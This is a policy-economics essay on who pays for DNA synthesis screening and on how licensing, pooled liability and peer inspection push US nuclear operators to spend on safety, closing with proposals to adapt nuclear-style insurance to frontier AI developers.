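Software is the easy part of DNA synthesis screening. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that free programs can check thousands of DNA letters per second. The paper was written by staff at Sentinel Bio, a charitable funder that campaigns for mandatory screening, but it is surely right that no company can still use the cost of software as an excuse not to screen.

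Deciding which sequences the software should flag is harder. About 1,400 viruses, bacteria and fungi are known to cause human disease, but only a small fraction could cause a catastrophe. When IFP published its paper in June, no government had issued a detailed enough list of sequences to flag, so companies used different databases. A company has to flag enough sequences to avoid shipping something dangerous, but not so many that it annoys honest customers.

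### What screening costs as DNA gets cheaper

A study cited by IFP put the cost of checking one customer at $14.04 when a person did all the work and $1.18 when an AI model gathered the information and a person reviewed the result. The AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the manual check adds 7 to 20 percent to a new customer's first order and the AI-assisted check 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Spread over 20 orders from the same customer, the manual check costs 70 cents per order.

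Investigating a flagged order costs more. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumed a cost of €100 per flagged order, and called this conservative because some companies reported that customer checks cost $20. If one order in 100 were flagged, investigations would add an average of €1 to the cost of each order.

Screening costs matter more as DNA gets cheaper. IFP reports that researchers spent $300,000 in 2002 to build the first poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and that the materials would now cost less than $1,000. A $14 customer check would have added 0.005 percent to the cost in 2002, but would add at least 1.4 percent today. AI-assisted checks could reverse this increase for a while, because they cut the cost of checking a customer about twelvefold.

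In *What Makes Biosecurity Sequence Screening Difficult?*, Battelle, which sells screening software, describes a further problem for small companies. Someone with a doctorate has to interpret the difficult matches, and that person's salary is hard to justify when orders arrive irregularly. If the reviewer costs $150,000 a year, that is 50 cents per order for a company that fills 300,000 orders a year and $50 for one that fills 3,000. Small companies can share a reviewer or hire one by the hour, but screening is still a fixed cost that favours large firms.

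### How a careful company loses the order

Two companies might sell the same gene for $100 and make $10 of profit on each order. If only one of them screens orders, at an average cost of $4 each, its profit falls to $6 per order and some of its deliveries arrive a few days late. If it raises its price to $104 to recover the cost, customers who care about price or speed will go to its rival.

RAND estimates that mandatory screening across the EU would avoid €6 of losses for every €1 spent. At that ratio, the $4 the careful company spends on screening each gene would avoid $24 of losses, but the benefit would be spread over the whole population and the company's owners would get almost none of it. If the price of a gene later fell to $50 and the profit to $5, the $4 would take 80% of the profit.

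The careful company's $4 would probably buy much less than $24 of protection while its rival still shipped orders without screening. IFP worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity expert, to model how the risk changes as more companies screen. In the model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent of companies barely reduces the risk, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 percent. The model depends on guesses about how attackers behave, but the general pattern is plausible because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. The first company to screen therefore pays the full cost when screening reduces the risk least.

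If a rule required both companies to screen, both could charge $104, customers would pay the extra $4, and neither company would gain by skipping the checks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reported that some companies in the United States, and many abroad, do not screen, to save money. Gammack complains that such companies may win the orders that careful ones delay or refuse, and he wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

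### Why large companies screen anyway

Screening became a public issue in 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) says that five major suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, the protocol covers checks on sequences and customers, record keeping, and guidelines for reporting worrying orders. Members promise to follow it, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

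Reputation probably explains much of the consortium's appeal. A well-known, publicly traded company with thousands of university customers would suffer badly if investigators traced an attack to its factory, while a small, little-known supplier has less to lose. The danger has also been easy to dismiss so far because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

Large companies also screen because some of their buyers need them to. In 2024 the White House published a screening framework, under which scientists with federal grants would have to buy DNA from suppliers that declared they followed it (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Customers*, 2024). Eurofins Genomics, a large supplier, made this declaration in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*. IFP also spoke to a German supplier that began paying for a premium screening tool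 because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. In the formula for a firm's choice, the framework raised B, the revenue that safety brings in.

Large suppliers may also want regulation because it would burden their small competitors more. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks of American screening policy. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, reply that free screening tools have made compliance much cheaper and that a uniform standard would let suppliers compete on equal terms. Their argument is convincing for software costs, but an expert reviewer's salary would be harder for small suppliers to afford. A shared review service could solve this problem.

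### How many suppliers screen, and how well

IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, with 33 percent in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the EU. Up to five times as many companies make short strands. The consortium has long claimed that its members account for about 80 percent of the world's capacity to make genes. That share offers limited reassurance, because an attacker would look for a careless supplier, which could be a small one. Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

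No public count shows how far the industry is from that target. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers in poorer countries have no legal duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue.

In the best-known test purchase, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, tried to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The researchers wanted to find out whether suppliers would notice the order and ask questions. Most apparently did not, although a supplier could argue that it had served a legitimate customer, since a single fragment is generally harmless and the researchers were not criminals.

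IFP acknowledges a heated debate about the methods of published research of this kind. It says that several unpublished studies, done with substantial help from industry and government, support the general finding that screening is inadequate. Some suppliers that said they screened did it poorly. Outsiders cannot check the unpublished studies, but there is a good reason to keep them private, since criminals could use a full report to choose which companies to order from.

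The same need for secrecy weakens the commercial incentive to pass a tough audit. A public list of suppliers that passed would bring them business, but it would also help an attacker work out which suppliers were missing. IFP therefore prefers national laws, which make every supplier in a country risky for an attacker to approach, even if a few break the rules.

IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where LoJack was introduced, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. The comparison supports secrecy better than partial coverage, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, while someone planning a pandemic may need to succeed only once.

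### The rules in late 2026

The purchasing rule in the 2024 American framework took effect on 26 April 2025, and nine days later President Trump ordered the government to revise or replace the framework. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, told readers of its official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, to wait for a new version, and the wait lasted 18 months.

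The White House published the replacement policy on 5 November 2026. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative explain that the policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 DNA letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

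Under the new policy, NIST will test suppliers and their software, whereas the old policy relied on suppliers' own assurances. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Suppose a university receives $500 million a year in federal research money. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it for a year is an expected loss of $500,000. If the university orders 10,000 genes a year and certified suppliers charge $4 more for each, compliance costs it $40,000 a year.

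The record-keeping rule could also improve suppliers' incentives, because eight years of records would make it easier to trace an order and hold the supplier liable.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that verified software has approved. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who worries about the machines that laboratories already own. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins.

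Privately funded laboratories can still buy from any supplier, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for certification. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University told reporters that the agency has a lot to do in a short time without knowing whether the money will come. A future president could withdraw the policy, since Congress did not pass it.

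Two bills pending in Congress could go further. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene suppliers whether or not their customers have federal grants. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, early in the session that begins in January 2027.

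*UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, from the British science ministry (DSIT), is advisory. The government has since named mandatory screening a priority, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would require screening throughout the EU.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Who has to comply | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
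| US framework of 2024 | No longer in force | Buyers with federal grants | Suppliers and research grants |
| US national policy of 2026 | Takes effect in stages until October 2027 | Buyers with federal grants, and suppliers that want their business | Suppliers, research grants and NIST |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Pending | Gene suppliers | Suppliers and all their customers |
| UK guidance | In force but voluntary | Nobody | Suppliers that choose to follow it |
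| EU Biotech Act | Proposal | Suppliers and professional users | Suppliers, customers and national authorities |

RAND estimated that, in the EU, voluntary guidance would bring net benefits of €193 million a year, a condition on research funding about €1.1 billion, and a legal requirement about €4.6 billion. The new American policy is a condition on research funding, so going by RAND's European estimates, it might bring about a quarter of the net benefits of a legal requirement.

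RAND's estimate of the benefits depends on the assumed chance of rare disasters, which nobody can measure well. Its net benefit of €4.6 billion, at a benefit-to-cost ratio of six to one, implies costs of about €900 million a year, far more than one would expect from $14 checks. Those costs include companies' compliance costs and the value of research that screening would delay, prevent or drive abroad. A British analysis found a smaller return of £3.50 per £1 and a net benefit of £150 million a year, which implies costs of about £60 million.

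### What philanthropy pays for

Companies pay for their own screening, but philanthropy has funded much of what makes it cheap, as well as the campaign to make it compulsory. SecureDNA, a free screening service, and the Common Mechanism, free screening software that companies can run on their own computers, both depended on donations. Donors also helped start the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. Member companies now provide part of the consortium's funding, one of the few cases in which industry has taken over costs that philanthropy used to cover.

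IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. If each costs $200,000 a year, a guess that includes overheads, the whole effort costs at most $10 million a year. That excludes employees who review orders at DNA companies. IFP wants five times as many people, which would raise the cost to up to $50 million at the same rate. It found nobody working full-time on benchtop machines, and *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), by Joshua Monrad and two colleagues at Sentinel Bio, repeated the finding in November.

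A field this small can depend heavily on one donor. Sentinel Bio's staff wrote IFP's strategy, and the organisation also helped pay for RAND's study and funded Fourth Eon Bio, which develops more advanced screening. Several apparently separate arguments for screening therefore share a funder, though this doesn't make the research wrong. The funder's priorities could also change. Monrad and his colleagues wrote that AI might make screening less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would move on to other defences.

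Some entrepreneurs expect the law to create a market for customer screening. The appeal *safely.bio customer screening for DNA synthesis providers*, on the charitable funding site Manifund, describes a start-up building software for customer checks before American and European rules require them. DNA companies could become its customers if the rules arrive, but without them most careless suppliers would not want the software.

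### Detection, clean air and masks

Screening can stop only some attacks, so other defences have to find an outbreak early or stop people from infecting one another. One way to find an outbreak is to sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from air travellers and look for anything new. Early detection helps everyone in the region, including people who paid nothing, so governments are the natural buyers. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, earned $334 million from biosecurity in 2022, mostly from Covid testing. This fell to $108 million in 2023 and $53 million in 2024 as emergency customers left, though the company still had government work, including tests on arriving travellers.

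Air disinfection has a better commercial case because it might also prevent colds and influenza. As an invented example, suppose an office's 50 employees each miss three days a year through such infections, at a cost of $300 a day. The employer loses $45,000 a year, so ultraviolet lamps that cut infections by a tenth would save $4,500 a year. The assumed cut in infections is the least certain of these figures. A randomised trial of ultraviolet disinfection in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found somewhat fewer infections, but the difference in its main analysis could have been due to chance. Better trials might create a real market, but no single landlord has much reason to pay for them, since every lamp maker could use the results.

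Hospitals and building sites buy masks regularly, but far fewer than a pandemic would require. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas manufacturer, expanded during the 2009 influenza pandemic and got into financial trouble when orders collapsed afterward. In January 2020 its co-owner, Mike Bowen, offered to restart idle machines that could make 1.7 million N95 masks a week. Because of that experience, he wanted a government commitment first, and the government did not take up the offer.

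Charities have tried to fill some of these gaps. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, works on ultraviolet light and better protective equipment, with support from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which has been the largest private donor to the field. Open Philanthropy also gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019. Such grants can pay for research and lobbying, but they could not pay to stockpile masks in bulk or install ultraviolet lamps in every school.

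### AI companies as funders

AI developers spend much more on one kind of biological defence than the whole DNA-security field spends on staff. Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons accounted for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. If that share applied to all of the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, the filters would cost about $240 million a year. If it applied to half of that spending, they would cost about $120 million a year, at least twelve times the estimate for DNA-security staff. Both figures are well below the earlier estimate of $720 million, which relied on an invented share of 4 percent of all compute.

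The filters may be less valuable per dollar than screening, since an attacker can switch to an open model with no filter but will still need DNA. However, filters can block dangerous advice that doesn't involve buying DNA.

It is also uncertain how much the AI models of 2026 would help an amateur. IFP describes a trial, partly funded by Sentinel Bio, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some using AI models from mid-2025. The models gave no substantial advantage on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, although participants who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. IFP expects later models to help novices more.

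Filters will continue to provide protection only while a developer is willing to annoy its biology customers or the law requires them. The money spent on filters stays inside the company, so it does not help a DNA supplier that cannot afford a reviewer.

OpenAI has invested in outside biosecurity companies. In October 2025 Valthos, which builds software to detect biological threats and help design responses, announced $30 million from OpenAI and two venture capital firms. The following month OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, which uses AI to look for biological threats and prepare treatments. The two investments total $45 million, including the other investors' shares. OpenAI plans to spend about that much on compute every eight hours in 2026.

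Unlike a grant-maker, OpenAI hopes to get its money back, so the start-ups will eventually need customers. Drug companies may buy some of their tools, but the obvious customer for defence against an engineered virus is a government. OpenAI's money therefore helps a start-up through its first years but doesn't solve the problem that vaccine makers face. OpenAI also invests because it wants to sell models that are good at biology, and visible progress on defence makes it easier to argue that governments should allow this. That motive could be strong for several years and then disappear if politicians lost interest.

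AI executives have also publicly supported screening. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports a call in June for mandatory screening and record keeping, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* lists Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among its supporters. ChinaTalk notes that screening costs AI developers little because DNA companies bear most of the expense. If the world had a million DNA customers, an illustrative figure, AI-assisted checks on all of them would cost $1.2 million. AI developers could easily pay that, but many suppliers would still not use the results unless a law required them to.

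Foundations could provide far larger sums. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience. If it spent 1 percent of that on protection against engineered pandemics over ten years, that would be $25 million a year, more than twice the estimated cost of all full-time work on DNA security. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and some of that may go to biosecurity.

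This money comes from commercial success, but it is philanthropy because the donors don't expect to profit from the protection. It also depends on AI companies' share prices. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of a cryptocurrency exchange, was one of the most ambitious new donors to pandemic prevention in 2022. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and said it probably could not honour many of its promised grants.

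## Nuclear plant safety: how licences, shared liability and peer inspection make operators pay

A nuclear operator that skips required safety work may have to stop selling electricity, whereas DNA suppliers usually keep their customers even if they skip screening. American operators spent more than $4 billion preparing their plants for extreme events in the five years after the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Strengthens Safety with Learnings from Fukushima* (2016). The institute (NEI) is the industry's trade association, so it was counting its own members' spending. In 2016, Platts, an energy publisher, put the worldwide total at $47 billion.

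The $4 billion came to about $40 million per reactor, or roughly 2 percent of the cost of generating the plants' electricity in those years. The money went towards protecting against reactor accidents, not preventing nuclear war.

### Why safety and upkeep are hard to separate

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025) gives more recent figures, using cost data that operators share through an industry group called EUCG. In 2023 dollars, capital spending at American plants fell from $11.08 billion in 2012 to $5.44 billion in 2023. More than half of that fall had little to do with safety, because it came from uprates, which are changes that let a reactor produce more power. Operators spent $3.18 billion on uprates in 2012 and $90 million in 2023.

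Capital spending to meet regulations was $786 million in 2006, peaked at $2.52 billion in 2014 and dropped to $341 million in 2023. New security rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001 began the rise, and the response to Fukushima continued it. (An older compilation gives $629 million for 2006 and $2 billion for 2015. Inflation would explain most of the difference.)

The $341 million is only about 1.4 percent of the cost of generating the electricity, but it is too narrow a measure of safety spending. It covers investments that regulators required and leaves out guards, operator training and the replacement of worn parts. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, ordered four new steam generators for one reactor at a cost of $160 million because the metal in the old ones tended to crack. A cracked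 tube can release radioactive water and can also force the plant to close for repairs, so an accountant could reasonably record the $160 million as safety, upkeep, or some of each.

The association also says that the industry invests about $8 billion a year in maintenance and upgrades. That is more than all capital spending in 2023, so it presumably includes some operating costs. Operating costs were about $15 billion in 2023 ($19.38 per megawatt-hour on roughly 770 million megawatt-hours). If a fifth of operating costs and a quarter of capital spending went to safety, the total would be about $4.3 billion a year, or $46 million per reactor. Both shares are guesses. Halving them gives $2.2 billion and doubling them gives $8.7 billion, so an outsider can only estimate safety spending at a few billion dollars a year.

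### What a day offline costs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the United States and can order one to shut down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor at full power produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $960,000 at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. A shutdown saves about $130,000 a day in fuel but little else, because the owner still has to pay the staff, so the owner loses about $830,000 a day. The Nuclear Energy Institute says the owner may also have to buy replacement power to meet its contracts, usually at a higher price.

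This makes much safety work profitable. If $2 million of extra maintenance prevents three days of unplanned shutdown, it saves about $2.5 million, even before counting any reduction in the risk of a meltdown. American reactors produced about 70 percent of their maximum output in 1991 and more than 90 percent by 2002. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that improvement is worth about $70 million a year at the same price. Owners achieve it by maintaining pumps, valves and control systems, the same equipment that cools the reactor in an emergency.

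The cost of a shutdown also gives an owner a reason to delay one. In 2001 the NRC wanted operators of certain reactors to check for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, persuaded the agency to let it run until February 2002. When the company shut the reactor down, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick.

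Running the plant for about six extra weeks was worth perhaps $35 million. The plant then stayed shut for two years, which cost about $600 million, more than a hundred times the NRC's $5.45 million fine. The high cost of losing permission to operate makes a licence a powerful incentive, but FirstEnergy already knew about that incentive when it chose to wait.

Some utilities can recover approved costs from their customers through regulated prices, while merchant plants sell electricity at market prices. In 2023 plants with regulated prices spent $9.63 of capital per megawatt-hour and merchant plants spent $3.72. This suggests that operators invest more readily when customers have to cover the cost. It doesn't prove that merchant plants are less safe, because they may differ in age and design or have finished their big projects earlier. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examined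 nuclear plants' finances after a House report raised concerns that financial pressure might affect safety.

### Operators pay for their own inspectors

A law signed in January 2019 requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. Operators pay an annual fee of about $5 million for each operating reactor, plus hourly charges for inspections and licence reviews. They would not pay these fees voluntarily, so the fees add safety spending that customer demand could not produce.

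Inspectors check, for example, that valves close and backup power works. Two of them normally have offices at the plant. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, Nilsen (2026) quotes an NRC employee who said inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

Because operators pay for the regulator, they also have a reason to want a smaller one. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Shelley Moore Capito welcomed a proposed NRC budget nearly $80 million below the previous year's and linked it to lower costs for industry (partly transcribed in EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). The cut comes to about $850,000 for each of 94 reactors, or roughly one day of lost output. A single serious fault that inspectors missed could easily cost an owner more.

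### How the liability pool works

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay for an accident and divides the bill among all reactor owners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of cover. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If the damage exceeds that amount, every owner contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. Owners pay nothing towards this second layer until an accident occurs.

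The pool has 95 reactors, including one at San Onofre in California that has closed but still takes part. The Congressional Research Service (2025) works out the total for one accident:

95 × $158.0 million + $500 million = $15.5 billion

A 5 percent surcharge can raise each reactor's share to $165.9 million, bringing the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised only to consider further help if that money runs out. In 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065.

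If an accident did $5 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay $500 million and reactor owners would pay the remaining $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. Constellation, the largest American operator, has about 20 reactors, so it would owe about $950 million even if the accident happened at another company's plant.

So the pool gives large operators a strong reason to care how small ones run their plants, but it does much less to make an owner careful at its own plant. Suppose an upgrade removes a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a severe accident that would do $400 billion of damage, Cooper's average estimate. The upgrade is worth $4 million a year to society, but it saves a single-reactor owner an average of only $1,700 a year in payments to the pool, plus $10,000 a year in expected damage to its own plant if the plant is worth $1 billion. Price-Anderson compensates victims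 more than earlier law would have, but its liability payments can't explain why operators spend billions of dollars on safety.

The pool is also small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. It would cover about a fifth of the low estimate for Fukushima, $74 billion. Insurers' payments so far have been far lower. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, where very little radiation escaped.

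### Inspection by other operators

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because one operator's accident could make the public distrust all of them.

INPO inspects each plant every 18 to 24 months, with teams that include engineers on loan from other utilities. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) explains that INPO documents any serious shortcoming and its causes as an "area for improvement". It then works with the plant to correct the problem. INPO also sends reports of accidents and near misses to other plants so that their operators can learn from them.

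After an inspection, INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them among the companies' chief executives, who dislike doing badly in front of their peers. Utilities fund INPO through their dues, and its budget was about $100 million in 2010, or roughly $1 million per reactor.

The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, found that INPO's grades also influenced operators' insurance premiums. The insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which is owned by the utilities it insures. According to AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities and also covers business interruption. The NRC requires $1.06 billion of property cover at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning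 up a damaged reactor, and no other insurer currently offers it. An operator that NEIL refused to insure could therefore have trouble keeping its licence.

NEIL's members pay for one another's accidents too. If NEIL ran short of money, it could charge each member up to ten times the member's annual premium, though AM Best noted in 2020 that it had never done so. NEIL also has its own nuclear engineers, who help members prevent losses. This avoids much of the problem Shavell described, where an insurer that can't observe precautions has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium.

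The industry's record improved greatly after 1979. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one by the 2000s. INPO was partly responsible, along with stricter NRC rules, better equipment and the rising value of uninterrupted output.

The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO works best when a regulator backs it. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, with little result. The NRC closed it in March 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board to say how badly the company was managing its nuclear plants, and the two top executives soon left. The board might well have ignored that letter if the plant had still been earning money.

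### Is the cap a subsidy?

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American group that often criticises the NRC, has long called the liability cap a subsidy. Operators keep the profit from selling electricity while the public carries most of the risk of a very large accident. The subsidy is worth roughly the chance of such an accident multiplied by the damage above the cap.

If each of the 94 reactors had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident causing $384 billion of damage above the pool, the subsidy would be worth about $360 million a year, or 47 cents per megawatt-hour, which is too little to matter much. At 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $3.6 billion a year, or about 15 percent of the cost of generating the electricity. The worldwide record is closer to 1 in 10,000, with two very large releases (Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years, though no American plant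 has Chernobyl's design. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth only about $600,000 per reactor a year, or $56 million for the present fleet. Critics are right that the cap is a subsidy, but nobody knows the probability of an accident well enough to say whether the subsidy is large.

The same uncertainty affects the dispute over upgrades. The NRC can require whatever it considers necessary for adequate protection, regardless of cost. For anything beyond that, it generally has to show that an upgrade would make a plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost.

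After Fukushima, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required portable backup equipment at every reactor, better instruments for spent-fuel pools, and improved emergency vents at reactors similar to those in Japan. Its staff had also recommended filters for those vents, at an estimated $15 million per reactor, so that operators could release pressure without releasing as much radioactive material. The commissioners declined to require the filters, which the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) considered a serious mistake.

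Suppose a $15 million filter would prevent $20 billion of harm in an accident at a reactor with 20 years left to run. If the yearly risk of an accident is 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit is $4 million and the filter fails the test. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is $40 million and it passes. Engineers estimate such risks by combining the failure rates of individual parts with the chance of human error. Their estimate can be much too low if they overlook an event that disables many parts at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

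The NRC's test also depended on the value it put on a human life. For more than two decades that was about $3 million, less than most other federal agencies used. The NRC has since raised it to about $9 million. Still, the test counts harm to the public, which an operator considering its own interests would mostly leave out.

The industry replies that some rules cost more than they save, and that an expensive rule can make the public less safe by helping to close a plant. By a common estimate based on European data, gas-fired electricity causes nearly three deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. At that rate, replacing a reactor that produces 8 terawatt-hours a year with gas would cause more than 20 deaths a year. That could easily exceed the number of deaths a small improvement in reactor safety would prevent.

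This is a good argument against expensive rules with small benefits, but it doesn't show that rules have closed many plants. NEI mainly blames the early closure of 13 reactors on cheap gas, competition from renewable energy and the design of electricity markets. Capital spending to meet regulations was small by 2023, although NEI doesn't separate out the staff operators employ to meet them. The industry's case is stronger for new reactors, because a long licence review delays all of a plant's revenue while interest builds up on the money already spent.

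### The American rule changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump, receptive to the industry's arguments, ordered an overhaul of the NRC, including an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactor licences. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* quotes Constellation's chief executive, who complained at the signing that regulators made companies answer "silly questions". POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the order enforces the deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can recover, so a slow review may cost the agency money.

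The largest change for existing plants came on 25 March 2026, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted to cut inspections. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the reduction in routine inspection hours at 38 percent and attributes it partly to 25 years of improving performance. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, puts the cut in security inspections at about 50 percent. Each plant will keep its on-site inspectors.

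The NRC has some grounds for the cuts. A senior official said inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning now find few problems. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025), the agency put 85 of 94 reactors in its highest performance category for 2024, and the other nine had only minor issues. But if operators behave well partly because they expect an inspection, finding few problems is weak evidence that inspections are unnecessary. Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the NRC, told Nilsen that Fukushima's operator had inspected itself and overlooked safety problems.

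The effect on incentives probably depends on the size of the fault. In the earlier example, an owner who skipped a $10 million measure faced a 1 in 10 chance each year that inspectors would close a $1 billion plant. If that chance fell by 38 percent, the expected loss would fall from $100 million to $62 million, still far more than the measure costs. For a less visible fault with a 1 in 80 chance of causing a closure, the same reduction would lower the expected loss from $12.5 million to less than $8 million, and the owner would save money by not spending $10 million to fix it.

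Operators are also taking over some of the NRC's work. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will stop leading force-on-force drills, in which a mock attack team tests a plant's guards, and will instead watch the operators run them. In July the agency proposed ending the rule that plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", but keeping the maximum doses the same. Its chairman told reporters that the change would remove ambiguity, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). Edwin Lyman of UCS warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases.

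Under another rule, published in November, the NRC's independent committee of safety experts will no longer routinely review licence renewals or the agency's safety research. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the expected saving at less than $400,000 a year, about what half a day's lost output costs at one reactor. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

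The loss of experienced staff may matter more than any single rule, because operators have less to fear from inspectors who don't yet know where to look. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs at the NRC. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people leaving were the most senior and that interns and fellows would replace them.

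### Copying these arrangements for AI

In a 2024 paper on catastrophic losses, Trout used nuclear insurance as a model for AI. He proposed requiring frontier developers to carry insurance and making them liable for AI catastrophes, up to a fixed limit, however careful they had been. Victims would claim from the developer alone, even if another company had contributed to the harm. The following year he suggested that an insurance requirement should encourage developers to set up a specialised insurer or a mutual like NEIL, and bar them from insuring themselves through companies they own.

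An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If the five large developers shared a $15 billion bill equally, each would owe $3 billion, nearly 20 times what a reactor owner pays per reactor. That would give Google a strong reason to ask how xAI tests its models. Equal shares would be hard on the smaller companies, and the obvious alternative is to charge by computing power. But outsiders' estimates of Google DeepMind's computing power differ by a factor of 2.5, so the members would first have to agree on how to measure it, which is much harder than counting reactors.

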